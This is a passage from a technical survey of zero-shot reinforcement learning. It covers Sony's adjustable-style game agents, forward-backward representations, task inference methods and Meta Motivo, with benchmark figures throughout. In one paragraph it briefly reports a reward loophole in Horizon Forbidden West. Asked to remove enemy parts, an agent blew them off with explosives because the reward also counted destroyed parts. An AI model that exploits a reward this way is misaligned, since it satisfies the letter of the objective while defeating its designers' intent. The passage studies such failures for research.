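In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial video games at Sony. They credit two earlier papers by de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2021 and 2022), whose agents took reward settings as input and showed distinct playing styles in a small turn-based game. The second paper used such agents for automated play-testing. The operator there would presumably be a game designer who wants to see how different kinds of player fare.

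Sony's agents have a reward with a fixed part and an adjustable part:

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

The fixed part of the reward is for the main task, such as winning a fight, and each weight θ encourages or discourages a style. In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, 18 weights cover choices such as close combat, traps and particular weapons. Training usually sets one weight to a random value and the rest to zero. Drawing all 18 independently made the agent much worse at following a single style. Unlike GIGAFLOW, the training program also relabels each stored step with four other sets of weights and recomputes the reward for each set. Without this relabeling, the agent won much less often and followed styles much less well.

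The researchers then tested six styles by varying each style's weight in equal steps and plotting the win rate against a style score, which for most styles is the share of damage that the agent deals in the requested way. For close combat, the win rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 40 per cent as the agent followed the style more strictly. An operator can use such a plot to choose a weight by its results. In similar tests in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a driver that saved fuel or tyres could go up to 60 per cent longer before a pit stop, but each lap took two to three seconds longer.

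When the researchers made the weight on the tyre wear penalty negative, the car developed a new style, drifting sideways through corners. The reward had loopholes here too. When asked to remove parts from an enemy machine, the agent used explosives to blow off several at once, because the reward counted destroyed parts as well as detached ones.

The adjustable agent, which can follow many styles, was not always worse than an agent trained for only one. When set to deal damage with electric shocks, it had a style score of 0.41 and won 99 per cent of its fights, while an agent trained only for that style scored 0.56 and won 71 per cent. When set to remove canisters, the adjustable agent did better on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles may improve exploration and what the network learns about the game.

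The weights stayed fixed during each training fight, but an operator can change them mid-fight. The agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to respond to a request to switch weapons. The researchers also combined a weapon or trap style with a type of ammunition, although training almost never activated exactly two styles together. The requested weapon or trap dominated in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the requested ammunition dominated in 12.

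In a further test, the agent fought two enemies at once, which it had never done in training. Against one Thunderjaw, a large and heavily armed machine, it won 75 per cent of its fights with an average style score of 0.77. Against two, it won only 23 per cent, but it followed the requested style almost as closely, with a score of 0.69.

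## Forward-backward representations, which turn a reward function into a policy

With successor features, an operator can reward an agent only for quantities that its designers chose in advance. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed a method without this restriction, called forward-backward representation (FB) after the two functions that the agent learns. From movements recorded without any rewards, the agent learns where it would spend its time under each of a large family of policies. The operator's reward function is later condensed into a task vector z, which selects a policy from the family.

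### Where a policy will spend its time

Dayan's list of expected visits to each state is no use to a robot with continuous joint angles, which almost never returns to exactly the same state. The successor measure counts time in regions instead, such as "within a metre of the dock":

M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in region X after t + 1 steps)

This is the expected discounted time the robot will spend in X if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. With γ at 0.99, the total time across all regions is 1 / (1 − γ), or 100.

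Values follow from it as they did from Dayan's list:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × r(x)

Here x runs over all places. But M describes only one policy, and a new reward usually requires a different one. The agent therefore needs the successor measures of all the policies an operator might want.

### From predicted visits to a policy

Touati and Ollivier approximate all of these measures with two learned functions:

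M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) × ρ(x)

The forward function F describes where policy z will go after action a. The backward function B describes the place x and how the robot can get there. Each outputs a vector of the same length, and ρ(x) is the share of the training log recorded at x. The rest follows in five steps:

1. Put the approximation into the formula for the value: Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z)·B(x) × ρ(x) × r(x).
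2. F does not depend on x, so it can move outside the sum. What remains inside is the average of B(x) × r(x) over the log: Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·E[B(x) r(x)].
3. That average holds everything the agent will use about the reward. Make it the task vector: z = E[B(s) r(s)].
4. The policies could be anything so far. Define policy z as the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.
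5. For the z from step 3, F·z is the policy's own value under the operator's reward. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own values. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, no other policy can do better.

Step 3 is the method's form of reward inference. A program samples states from the log, multiplies each state's B by its reward, and averages the results. The operator can supply the reward as a formula or as a set of labelled states.

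If the approximation is exact, the selected policy is optimal for any reward. Vectors of a practical length only approximate the measures, which leaves some rewards poorly served. Touati and Ollivier also limit the damage from an imperfect fit. If F·B is off by at most ε on average, the policy falls short of the best possible return by at most:

3ε × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, no policy can collect more than 100. F·B also averages 100 over the log, so an error of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand. An error of that size limits the loss to 3 points. An error of one per cent, which is 1, gives a limit of 300, and this guarantees nothing because it is more than any policy can collect.

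### Two requests at the fork

Suppose the warehouse robot's log contains three states equally often: the fork, the dock and the shelf. For simplicity, B gives each state a vector with two entries, with B(dock) = (1, 0) and B(shelf) = (0, 1). To send the robot to the shelf, an operator sets the reward to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The fork and the dock then contribute nothing to the average of reward times B, so z = B(shelf)/3 = (0, 1/3). If the reward is 1 only at the dock, z = (1/3, 0).

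| Reward of 1 at | z | F(left) | F(right) | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | (0, 1/3) | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Dock | (1/3, 0) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | 5/3 | 1/3 |

The robot moves right to reach the shelf and left to reach the dock. Values can exceed 1 because the robot can stay at the rewarded place and collect the reward at every step.

F(left) differs between the rows because F also takes z as an input, and z determines what the robot does after the turn. If the robot is heading for the dock, it will stop there, so the entry for the dock is 5. If it is heading for the shelf, it will only pass the dock, so the entry for the dock is 2.

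For a reward at both places, the program adds the two task vectors to get (1/3, 1/3). It can't add the values in the table, because a robot can't wait at the dock and the shelf at once, so the network has to compute F again for the new z.

### Rewards, goals and demonstrations

When the task is to reach a goal, the reward is at a single place, so the task vector is a multiple of B(goal). Scaling the vector doesn't change the best policy, so the program can set z = B(goal) without any labelled states.

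The operator can also add a penalty. "Go to the dock but stay off the wet floor", which a robot with only a target position as input could not receive, becomes:

z = B(dock) − λ × B(wet floor)

The number λ sets how bad the wet floor is. Touati and Ollivier tried such requests in two mazes, on a simulated arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents reached their targets and avoided forbidden positions that the researchers had chosen only after training. The agents also went to the nearer of two equally good targets. For these combined requests, the paper shows example paths but no success rates.

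The same formula can turn a demonstration into z. Suppose the reward at each place is the demonstrator's share of time there divided by the log's share, ρ(x). In the average over the log, ρ(x) cancels, and z becomes the average of B over the demonstrated states. A demonstrator who spends three-quarters of the time at the dock and a quarter at the shelf gives z = (0.75, 0.25). The robot then maximizes that reward, so it may stay at the dock all day instead of dividing its time as the demonstrator did. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that Pirotta and colleagues have shown that models built on successor measures can imitate new behaviour from a few demonstrations.

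### Training without rewards

Successor measures have the same recursive structure as successor features: the time at x is one step if the robot lands there next, plus γ times the time predicted from the next state. The training loss penalizes predictions that break this relation. In the version that Touati and colleagues used for their later benchmark, it is:

L = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, π(s′, z), z)·B̄(x))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

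Here s′ is the state that followed s in the log, and x is a state drawn at random from the same log. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the target steady. The squared term pushes the prediction for x towards γ times the prediction from the next state. The last term raises the prediction for s′, the state the robot reached. It comes from multiplying out the square of the full relation, and it lets the program train on samples from the log without computing ρ.

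One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of transitions (s, a, s′), a batch of unrelated states x and a batch of random task vectors z.
2. The policy network proposes an action for each s′ and z.
3. The program computes the loss and adjusts F and B to reduce it.
4. It adjusts the policy network towards actions with a higher F·z.
5. It moves the copies a little towards the current networks.

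Another term in the loss fixes the scale of B, because doubling F and halving B would not change any prediction.

None of these steps uses a reward. The random task vectors stand for rewards that an operator might choose later. Unlike the robot arm, the agent does not need replacement targets, because the networks can learn from every transition, whatever state it reaches.

The training is circular, because F predicts the behaviour of policies that F itself defines. As the policies improve, the correct predictions change. Touati and Ollivier note that training is a search for a fixed point, where the predictions and policies agree.

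F holds the successor features of a rescaled version of B. An agent that learned both features and successor features from this relation alone could satisfy it by setting them all to zero. The last term in the FB loss prevents this by rewarding predictions of the states that the robot reaches, so FB needs no separate rule for choosing features.

Designers can still narrow what the agent learns. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images but gave B only the character's position. The operator could then set any reward based on position, but no other kind. With long enough vectors, the agent reached its targets about as often as a goal-conditioned agent with relabelled targets, and it learned faster. In a grid maze with vectors of only 25 entries, the FB agent often stopped right next to its goal.

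### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

These first tests mostly concerned reaching places. Touati and colleagues then compared FB with ten forms of successor features on a wider range of rewards, in four simulated environments:

- a moving point that had to reach 20 goals in a maze, counted as one task
- a two-legged walker that had to stand, walk, run and flip
- a "cheetah" that had to walk and run, forwards and backwards
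- a four-legged robot that had to stand, walk, run and jump

The researchers trained the agents on three logs from programs that had explored without a task. They then gave each agent 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the maze, where they gave it the goal itself. Task vectors had 50 entries, or 100 in the maze.

The ten rivals differed only in how they learned their features. Many methods did well with the four-legged robot, even one with random features, so that robot did little to separate them. The other three environments did more:

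| Method | What the features must do | Did well on |
|---|---|---|
| FB | Predict where many policies will go | Maze, walker, cheetah |
| Laplacian | Change little between successive states but differ across the log | Maze, walker, cheetah |
| Long-run prediction | Predict where the log's own policy will go | Walker, cheetah |
| Next-state prediction | Predict the next state | Walker, cheetah |
| Inverse curiosity | Reveal which action led from one state to the next | Walker, cheetah |
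| One-step probabilities | Predict how likely each next state is | Maze |
| Four others and random features | Various, such as reconstructing the state | None of the three |

A complete description of the state may still make poor features. In the maze, the coordinates x and y fully describe the point's state, but a weighted sum of them is always highest at an edge, so no weights can reward a spot in the middle above all others. A small number of features can be enough if they are the right ones. On a loop of n places where the agent can move either way, it can reach every place by the best route using only two features, the sine and cosine of its position.

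Touati and colleagues suggest that FB gains from predicting far ahead. A robot's state barely changes in a single step, whatever the robot does, so one-step predictions differ little between courses of action, but the differences grow over time.

FB averaged 81 per cent of the score of TD3, the specialist trained on the same log. On the log from RND, an explorer that seeks unfamiliar states, it reached 85 per cent. The Laplacian features came second, averaging 74 per cent. The choice of log mattered separately from the choice of method. APS, which learns features while it explores, did badly as a zero-shot agent, but the log it collected was on average about as useful as RND's.

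### Small and narrow logs

Those logs came from programs built to explore. A company's records of a working machine would be far less varied. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen trace the problem with less varied logs to the action π(s′, z) in the loss. The policy chooses this action, which may never occur in the log. If the network overestimates the action's value, the log has no data to correct the error. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose overestimated ones, and training then spreads the errors through F and B. As the logs became smaller and less varied, the predicted values rose, although the resulting policies did badly.

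In a simple demonstration, the researchers deleted every leftward move from a maze log. The remaining moves were still enough for an agent to reach two goals. FB reached neither, because it overvalued moves that were missing from the log.

Their remedy adds a penalty during training. One version lowers F·z for actions outside the log, across all the sampled task vectors. The other lowers the predicted visits, F·B, on the principle that an untried action probably leads nowhere useful. The table gives average returns over 17 tasks:

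| Training log | FB | Penalty on values | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND explorer, full | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN explorer, full | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random actions, full | 111 | 131 | 133 |
| All three, full | 256 | 267 | 271 |
| All three, cut to 100,000 transitions each | 99 | 148 | 136 |

FB lost more than half its return when trained on smaller logs, and the penalties recovered only part of the loss. TD3's return also fell on the small logs, so FB still scored 80 per cent of TD3's return, almost the same percentage as in the earlier benchmark.

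Training on narrow logs hurt performance even more. Jeen and colleagues trained FB on D4RL logs from agents that had practised a single task, then tested it on that task. It reached only 10 per cent of the score of CQL, a conservative method trained only for that task. The penalty on values raised this to about 68 per cent.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB predicted many negative values for the time a robot would spend in a place, which are impossible, along with enormous positive ones. The penalty on visits reduced these errors but didn't remove them, and larger networks of the same type brought no measurable gain.

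Their own method, BREEZE, makes three changes:

- It estimates the value of the next state from actions in the log, leaning towards the best of them.
- A diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, learns to imitate the more valuable logged actions. The agent draws several candidates from it and takes the one with the highest F·z.
- F and B use attention.

On 100,000 transitions from the RND log, BREEZE scored 525 with the walker and 474 with the four-legged robot, while FB scored 264 and 176. BREEZE beat FB in 11 of 12 combinations of log and robot at that size. On the full RND log the gaps were smaller, at 693 to 661 with the walker and 725 to 671 with the four-legged robot. For the full logs, Zheng and colleagues recorded each method's best average during training. An operator who had only the log could not know when to stop training, so these scores somewhat overstate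 the performance an operator could expect. BREEZE needs more computation than FB because it runs the diffusion model to choose actions.

Their results cast some doubt on whether the penalties are harmless when data are plentiful. With full logs, the value-penalizing version scored lower than plain FB in 10 of 12 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs.

Other researchers also try to keep training close to recorded behaviour. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents a one-step version of FB that trains on both the next state and the next action from the log. Tirinzoni and colleagues use recordings of human movement to keep their humanoid agent's policies natural.

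### FB against newer methods

In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on 65 tasks, with the same network design and similar tuning for each. Their own method, TD-JEPA, also predicts the long-run future of many policies, but it learns one code for the robot's current state and another for the features that an operator can reward. The agents received either numbers, such as joint angles, or camera images. The results below are returns out of a maximum of 1,000 for the control tasks and success rates in per cent for the goal tasks, which come from OGBench. RLDP is Jajoo and colleagues' method.

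| Tasks and input | FB | RLDP | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, numbers | 648 | 610 | 661 |
| Control, images | 456 | 526 | 629 |
| Goals, numbers | 39 | 27 | 38 |
| Goals, images | 40 | 39 | 41 |

With numerical inputs, FB still performed about as well as the newest method four years after FB was published. With images, it fell well behind on the control tasks. These results are averages, and FB's relative performance varied widely between tasks. When trained on one log of exploratory movement in a medium-sized maze, FB guided the ant to its goal in 52 per cent of attempts, while no other method exceeded 21 per cent. In a scene with several objects to manipulate, FB succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, compared with 38 per cent for TD-JEPA.

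Jajoo and colleagues question whether learning good features requires successor measures. Their method, RLDP, learns features by predicting those of the next few states from the current state and the logged actions. Training on this prediction alone makes the features of different states grow alike, which limits the rewards they can express, so RLDP adds a penalty to keep them distinct. It then freezes the features and uses them to train successor features and policies. Because the features depend only on logged actions, they can't be distorted by a policy choosing actions that are missing from the data.

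On 16 control tasks, the average returns were almost identical: 586 for RLDP, 576 for FB and 580 for PSM, another method based on successor measures. Untrained random features averaged 170. The methods differed far more on individual tasks. FB scored 977 on making the walker flip, compared with 493 for RLDP, but RLDP scored 733 on making the four-legged robot jump, compared with 567 for FB. With four training runs per method, the small gap in the averages is no reason to prefer any of the three.

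RLDP had a clearer advantage on the narrow D4RL logs, where it beat the other methods on five of six tasks, even though all the methods also had a penalty for departing from the logged actions. But Bagatella and colleagues describe the OGBench logs as narrow too, and RLDP did considerably worse than FB on those when both received numbers. Each D4RL log records one task, while many of the OGBench logs record trips to many places, so the two comparisons may involve different kinds of narrowness.

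Methods that accept any reward still seem to be worse at reaching target locations than methods that accept only goals. For the ant in OGBench's large maze, FB succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts after training on longer trips and 50 per cent after training on short ones. In Park and colleagues' tests, HIQL, which accepts only goals, scored 91 and 67 per cent after training on the same logs. The two groups of researchers tuned their agents differently, so the exact gap is uncertain, but an operator who only needs to send a robot to places may do better with a goal-conditioned policy.

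## Whether one representation can serve every reward

An FB agent is guaranteed to find the best behaviour for every reward only if F and B reproduce the successor measures exactly, but its task vector has perhaps 50 or 100 entries. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach asked when F and B can be exact.

### More rewards than a task vector can hold

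Suppose a world has n combinations of a state and an action. The successor measures of one policy form a table with n rows and n columns, in which each row gives the expected future from one combination. No row is a weighted sum of the others. A table computed from vectors with d entries can have at most d such independent rows, so F and B can be exact only if d is at least n. A warehouse with 1,000 places and 4 possible moves would need vectors with 4,000 entries. If rewards depend only on the place, 1,000 entries are enough, but the task vector is then as long as the reward function, so it doesn't compress it. With continuous positions, n is infinite, and no finite network can represent F and B exactly.

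If the vector is shorter than that, different rewards have to share one. Suppose the dock and the stairs beside it have the same embedding, B = (1, 0), and each makes up a third of the log. The operator wants the robot to go to the dock and keep off the stairs, and sets the reward to 1 at the dock and −1 on the stairs:

z = B(dock)/3 − B(stairs)/3 = (0, 0)

The predicted value of every action, F·z, is now 0, so the policy can't use these values to choose between actions. Raising the rewards to 1,000 and −1,000 leaves the task vector at (0, 0) and the predicted values at 0, although the true value of driving to the dock is now a thousand times higher. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that every FB representation with fewer than n entries has rewards like this, for which the error in the predicted values has no upper limit.

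Other requests produce the wrong instruction. A reward of 2 at the dock and −1 on the stairs gives z = (1/3, 0), the same vector as a reward of 1 on the stairs alone, so the robot may drive to the stairs.

A trained network would probably give the two places slightly different embeddings, such as (1, 0.01) for the dock. The first request would then leave a tiny remainder, (0, 0.003). Many programs rescale task vectors to a standard length, which would turn the remainder into a full-strength instruction, (0, 1). The remainder may reflect either a real difference between the dock and the stairs or an accident of training.

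The proof doesn't show how often operators would ask for such rewards. A short vector can be enough when each reward is for reaching a single place, as on the loop that needed only two features.

### No proof that training settles

When an agent learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, each round of the ideal update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimate converges to a unique solution. With γ at 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 rounds. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that FB loses this convergence guarantee because F and its policies depend on each other. They don't show that training must fail, and whether it reliably reaches a correct solution is still open.

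They looked for evidence in a world small enough to calculate the right answers. The agent starts in one of three states and can stay there or move permanently to either of the others. One test relies on the fact that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes the best policy. A robot that earns 3 at the dock and 1 everywhere else should take the same route as one that earns 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. An exact F must therefore be identical for both sets of rewards.

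After 100,000 training steps, FB still failed this test by about 0.0001, and its predicted visits were off by about 0.04. These errors are small, and the policies were close to optimal. But the researchers had trained FB on the exact successor measures instead of samples, so the remaining errors can't be due to noisy data.

### One step of improvement

The proposed alternative, one-step FB, removes the circular dependency. F no longer takes z as an input, and during training the robot's next action comes from the log instead of the policy. F therefore predicts where the logged behaviour leads, which stays the same throughout training. The finished policy still takes the action with the highest F·z.

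In the three-state world, all of one-step FB's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. The paper describes these errors as 100,000 times smaller than FB's, but the two methods have different targets. One-step FB only has to represent the logged behaviour, while FB has to represent the best behaviour for every reward.

The simpler target can lead to worse choices when a good result takes several good decisions. Suppose a right turn leads to a certain reward of 0.2. A left turn leads to a second fork, where one branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The logged robots took the rewarding branch one time in ten. Ignoring discounting, one-step FB assigns the left turn a value of 0.1, so the robot turns right and never reaches the second fork, where it would have chosen correctly. With FB, if training works, the policy learns to take the rewarding branch, and the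 value of the left turn rises to 1.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach compared one-step FB with FB in ten domains, each with four or five tasks. They report an average gain of 24 per cent over FB in the abstract, but in the main text they report that one-step FB scored 1.4 times as much, which matches the mean of the ten ratios. One-step FB did worse than FB in two domains, scoring 379 against 400 on the two-legged walker and succeeding 11 per cent of the time against 16 per cent in a maze with teleporters.

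The average depends heavily on a few results. With the four-legged robot, the score rose from 246 for FB to 645 for one-step FB. Plain FB scored 671 with a four-legged robot in the tests of BREEZE, though perhaps on a different log, so some of the gain may come from comparing against a weak version of FB. In another domain, an increase from 2 to 3 per cent enters the average as a ratio of 1.5. Still, one-step FB did better in eight of the ten domains, so a single step of improvement seems to have been enough to compete with FB on these tasks.

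### Fitting the features to likely requests

If a short task vector has to confuse some rewards, designers can try to choose which ones. Researchers usually judge a zero-shot agent by its average return over a set of test tasks. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes training the agent to maximize that average. Since the designers don't know what operators will ask for, they have to assume a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward. Ollivier shows how to train for several:

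- White noise, where the reward at each state is independent of all the others.
- Smooth rewards, where states that follow one another in the log tend to have similar rewards.
- A single goal, chosen at random.
- Several scattered goals with random weights, some of which may be negative.

Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given task vector is optimal for the average of all the rewards sharing that vector. Suppose a reward of 1 at the dock and a reward of 1 on the stairs share a vector, and the designers expect nine requests for the dock for every request for the stairs. The average reward is 0.9 at the dock and 0.1 on the stairs, so the robot goes to the dock even when an operator asks for the stairs. The policy doesn't hedge between the two, because hedging would lower the average return. He notes that this would change if training also accounted for how much the return varies between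 rewards.

The prior over rewards matters even when nobody has chosen one. The usual method for successor features fits the reward with the features and then optimizes a policy for the fitted reward. Ollivier shows that this method is the best on average if rewards are white noise, but the proof doesn't in general extend to single goals. He recommends a mixture of priors as the best chance of covering unknown tasks, and warns that using only priors with rewards at every state can produce unexpectedly narrow features.

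A reward that the designers thought unlikely hardly affects the average that training optimizes, so the agent can learn a representation that confuses it with a common one. If the prior contains only single goals, the reward "1 at the dock, −1 on the stairs" never occurs, and training doesn't favour features that can express it. A prior of scattered goals with negative weights would include it. The operator of a finished agent can't change the prior and may not know what it was.

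### When least squares misses the dock

Even with suitable features, a program can choose the wrong task vector. Most programs infer it by least squares, the same method that finds the weights for successor features. FB averages reward times B, which is the same calculation apart from a rescaling. Every labelled state counts equally, so an error at the one state that matters may have little effect on the total error when there are thousands of others.

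Suppose the warehouse robot has two features, "indoors" and "wet", and a log of 100 states:

| Place | Logged states | Features | Requested reward | Reward after least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry aisle | 90 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Wet yard | 9 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.37 |
| Wet dock, indoors | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −0.16 |

The best fit, with weights of 0.21 and −0.37, is nearly right for the aisle but makes the dock a place to avoid, so the robot waits in the aisle. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 would fit the 100 states far worse, but they would make the dock the best place and send the robot there.

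In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the return lost through a poor fit. The loss is at most the largest error in the fitted reward at any state, multiplied by the difference between where the resulting policy spends its time and where the best policy would. The fitted reward can therefore be wrong without any loss, as long as the two policies spend their time in the same places.

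Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares solution and divides the labelled states into those with high and low rewards. It then adjusts the task vector to raise the fitted rewards of the first group and lower those of the second, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. This takes about a second and doesn't change the agent's weights. On nine groups of OGBench tasks with numerical inputs, BLS raised FB's average success rate from 41 to 45 per cent and TD-JEPA's from 33 to 45 per cent. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

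A longer task vector does not necessarily solve the problem. Tu and colleagues varied the length for an ant in a medium-sized maze, using features from HILP, a method that learns distances between states. The number of labelled states stayed the same. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Entries in the task vector | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71 | 85 |
| 50 | 74 | 88 |
| 100 | 59 | 88 |
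| 200 | 25 | 82 |
| 500 | 9 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 83 |

The rank condition favours longer vectors, but here they made least squares much less reliable.

Better inference may also close some of the gap between agents that accept any reward and agents that accept only goals. HILP can train both kinds. On OGBench, the goal-conditioned version succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts. The version that infers its task from a reward succeeded in 31 per cent with least squares and 39 per cent with BLS. The goal-conditioned version was still better at some tasks with several objects.

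BLS relies on the rule of thumb that the best policy visits high-reward states most. It doesn't always help, and with it FB's success rate in one large maze fell from 52 to 46 per cent. The best penalty strength also depends on how rare the rewards are, so it needs some tuning.

### Rewards that the agent has to discover

All these methods need a set of states that someone has already labelled with rewards. If the reward is a customer's rating or the current price of electricity, the agent may learn it only by acting. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent infer its task vector as it goes. At every step, their method, OpTI-BFM, works as follows:

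1. It estimates the task vector by least squares from the rewards received so far, and calculates a region around the estimate that probably contains the true vector.
2. It samples 128 task vectors from a region of this kind. For each one, it adds the return that the corresponding policy should collect to a bonus for how uncertain that return is.
3. The agent takes one action under the vector with the highest total, and observes the reward.

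Suppose the warehouse robot has been to the dock several times and estimates its value at 0.3, give or take 0.05. It has never been to the shelf, which could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The optimistic values are 0.35 for the dock and 1 for the shelf, so the robot tries the shelf. If the shelf is worth 0, the robot goes back to the dock.

Rupf and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return an agent loses while it is still learning what the task is. For a version that changes its task vector only between episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks roughly as d/√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. The proof assumes that the successor features are perfect and can express the reward. In simulated control tasks where these assumptions didn't fully hold, the agent still needed only a handful of episodes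 to match or exceed the usual method, which had far more labelled data. A variant gives less weight to old rewards, so the agent can follow an objective that changes while it works.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, by Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, presents a similar method and tests it in a grid of 81 cells. The agent found the best policy after 100 to 150 steps, so in a grid this small, labelling every cell would have taken fewer rewards. The agent's exploration also depended on how finely its features distinguished places. When the features recorded only which of nine regions it was in, it had no incentive to visit the far corners of a region.

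Exploration can't make up for a missing feature. If a robot had the same embedding for the dock and the stairs, and received a reward of 1 at the dock and −1 at the stairs, least squares would treat the difference as noise around an average of 0. Exploration also carries a risk that labelled data avoids, since the robot may have to drive across the wet floor to find out that the operator objects to it.

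The representation may also fail if the environment changes. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used OpTI-BFM in a grid whose cells they could rearrange. Agents trained without rewards in one arrangement adapted to new rewards there. Agents trained in several arrangements adapted very poorly, even in those arrangements, because they could not tell which one they were in. Adding a network that infers the arrangement from recent experience restored much of the ability to adapt.

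### Objectives that no reward can express

Some objectives would be out of reach even with an unlimited task vector. The rewards discussed so far are Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, or on the next state, but not on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole trajectories. It proves that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

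One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. In the warehouse version, the robot passes two forks on every lap, and the operator wants it to turn left at one or both. Left-left, left-right and right-left are equally acceptable, and right-right is unacceptable. If left-left and left-right are both optimal, the two turns at the second fork must be equally good. If left-left and right-left are both optimal, the two turns at the first fork must be equally good, so right-right is optimal as well.

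The operator can avoid the problem by accepting a ranking among the good policies. A reward of 1 for every left turn gives left-left a higher return than left-right or right-left, and right-right the lowest. So some of these failures result from requiring all acceptable policies to score the same. Others may not matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so an operator watching the robot would see no difference. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task in a given finite environment, or show that none exists.

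Objectives that call for variety are a more practical problem. Suppose a patrol robot should use two corridors equally often. If one corridor earns more, the best policy always takes that one. If they earn the same, an even split is no better than any other. FB typically learns policies that always take the same action in the same state, so it may have no policy that splits the time evenly. The same problem arises when imitating a demonstrator who divides time between the dock and the shelf.

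In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) let the operator specify any smooth function of how often the robot takes each action in each state, which they call a general utility. Such a function can reward an even split between the corridors, or penalize the product of the times spent turning right at the two forks. That product is zero unless the robot turns right at both.

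Their method, soft FB, gives the policies a bonus for random actions during training. The direction of the task vector still determines what to pursue, and its length determines how strictly to pursue it. Actions are completely random at length 0 and have almost no randomness near length 1. To find a policy for a general utility, a program samples 1,024 task vectors, predicts what the robot would do under each one, and picks the vector with the best predicted result.

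The researchers first tried this in a simple world where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. Both methods used a separately trained generative model to predict visits, and higher scores are better:

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a demonstrator who varies its actions | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Cover all points evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Collect reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |

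The constrained result varied widely between runs (±0.52). Soft FB also needed accurate predictions of visits. Its score for even coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.49 when the program used F and B to predict visits, without the generative model.

With simulated robots, soft FB's largest gains over FB were in the variety of actions. It made the walker's actions far more varied, but matched the states an expert visited only about as well as FB did. The proof that soft FB contains a nearly optimal policy for every general utility requires an exact representation. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that capturing every random policy would take task vectors with infinitely many entries, so a practical agent learns a narrower set of policies.

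## Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid given goals and rewards

The walkers and four-legged robots in the earlier FB tests have few joints, and a program that explores without a task can collect a varied log of their movements. A human body has many more joints and falls over easily. Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta trained Meta Motivo, a policy for a simulated humanoid, with a modified version of FB called FB-CPR. An operator can give it a reward function, a target pose or a movement to copy. The researchers call it a behavioral foundation model, a policy pre-trained on broad behaviour that an operator can direct to many tasks through its inputs. Meta has released the model for non-commercial use.

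### Why plain FB fails on a human body

The simulated body has 24 segments, 23 of them powered. At each step, the policy takes in 358 numbers that describe the body's posture and motion, and it outputs 69 numbers that set target positions for the joints.

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained plain FB on this body by letting it practise in the simulator. It achieved about 10 per cent of the specialists' return, reached none of the target poses and followed none of the recorded movements. It learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing.

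F and B learn from the states that the body visits, and a body that keeps falling rarely visits useful ones. The poorly trained networks then define poor policies, which bring in no better data. The agent explored only by adding random noise to its actions, and random noise across 69 controls almost never produces a step. FB's task vector can also represent only some of the countless ways of moving, and nothing in FB determines which ones. The researchers report that in such conditions FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) likewise concludes that FB's limitations greatly hinder its use on humanoid robots.

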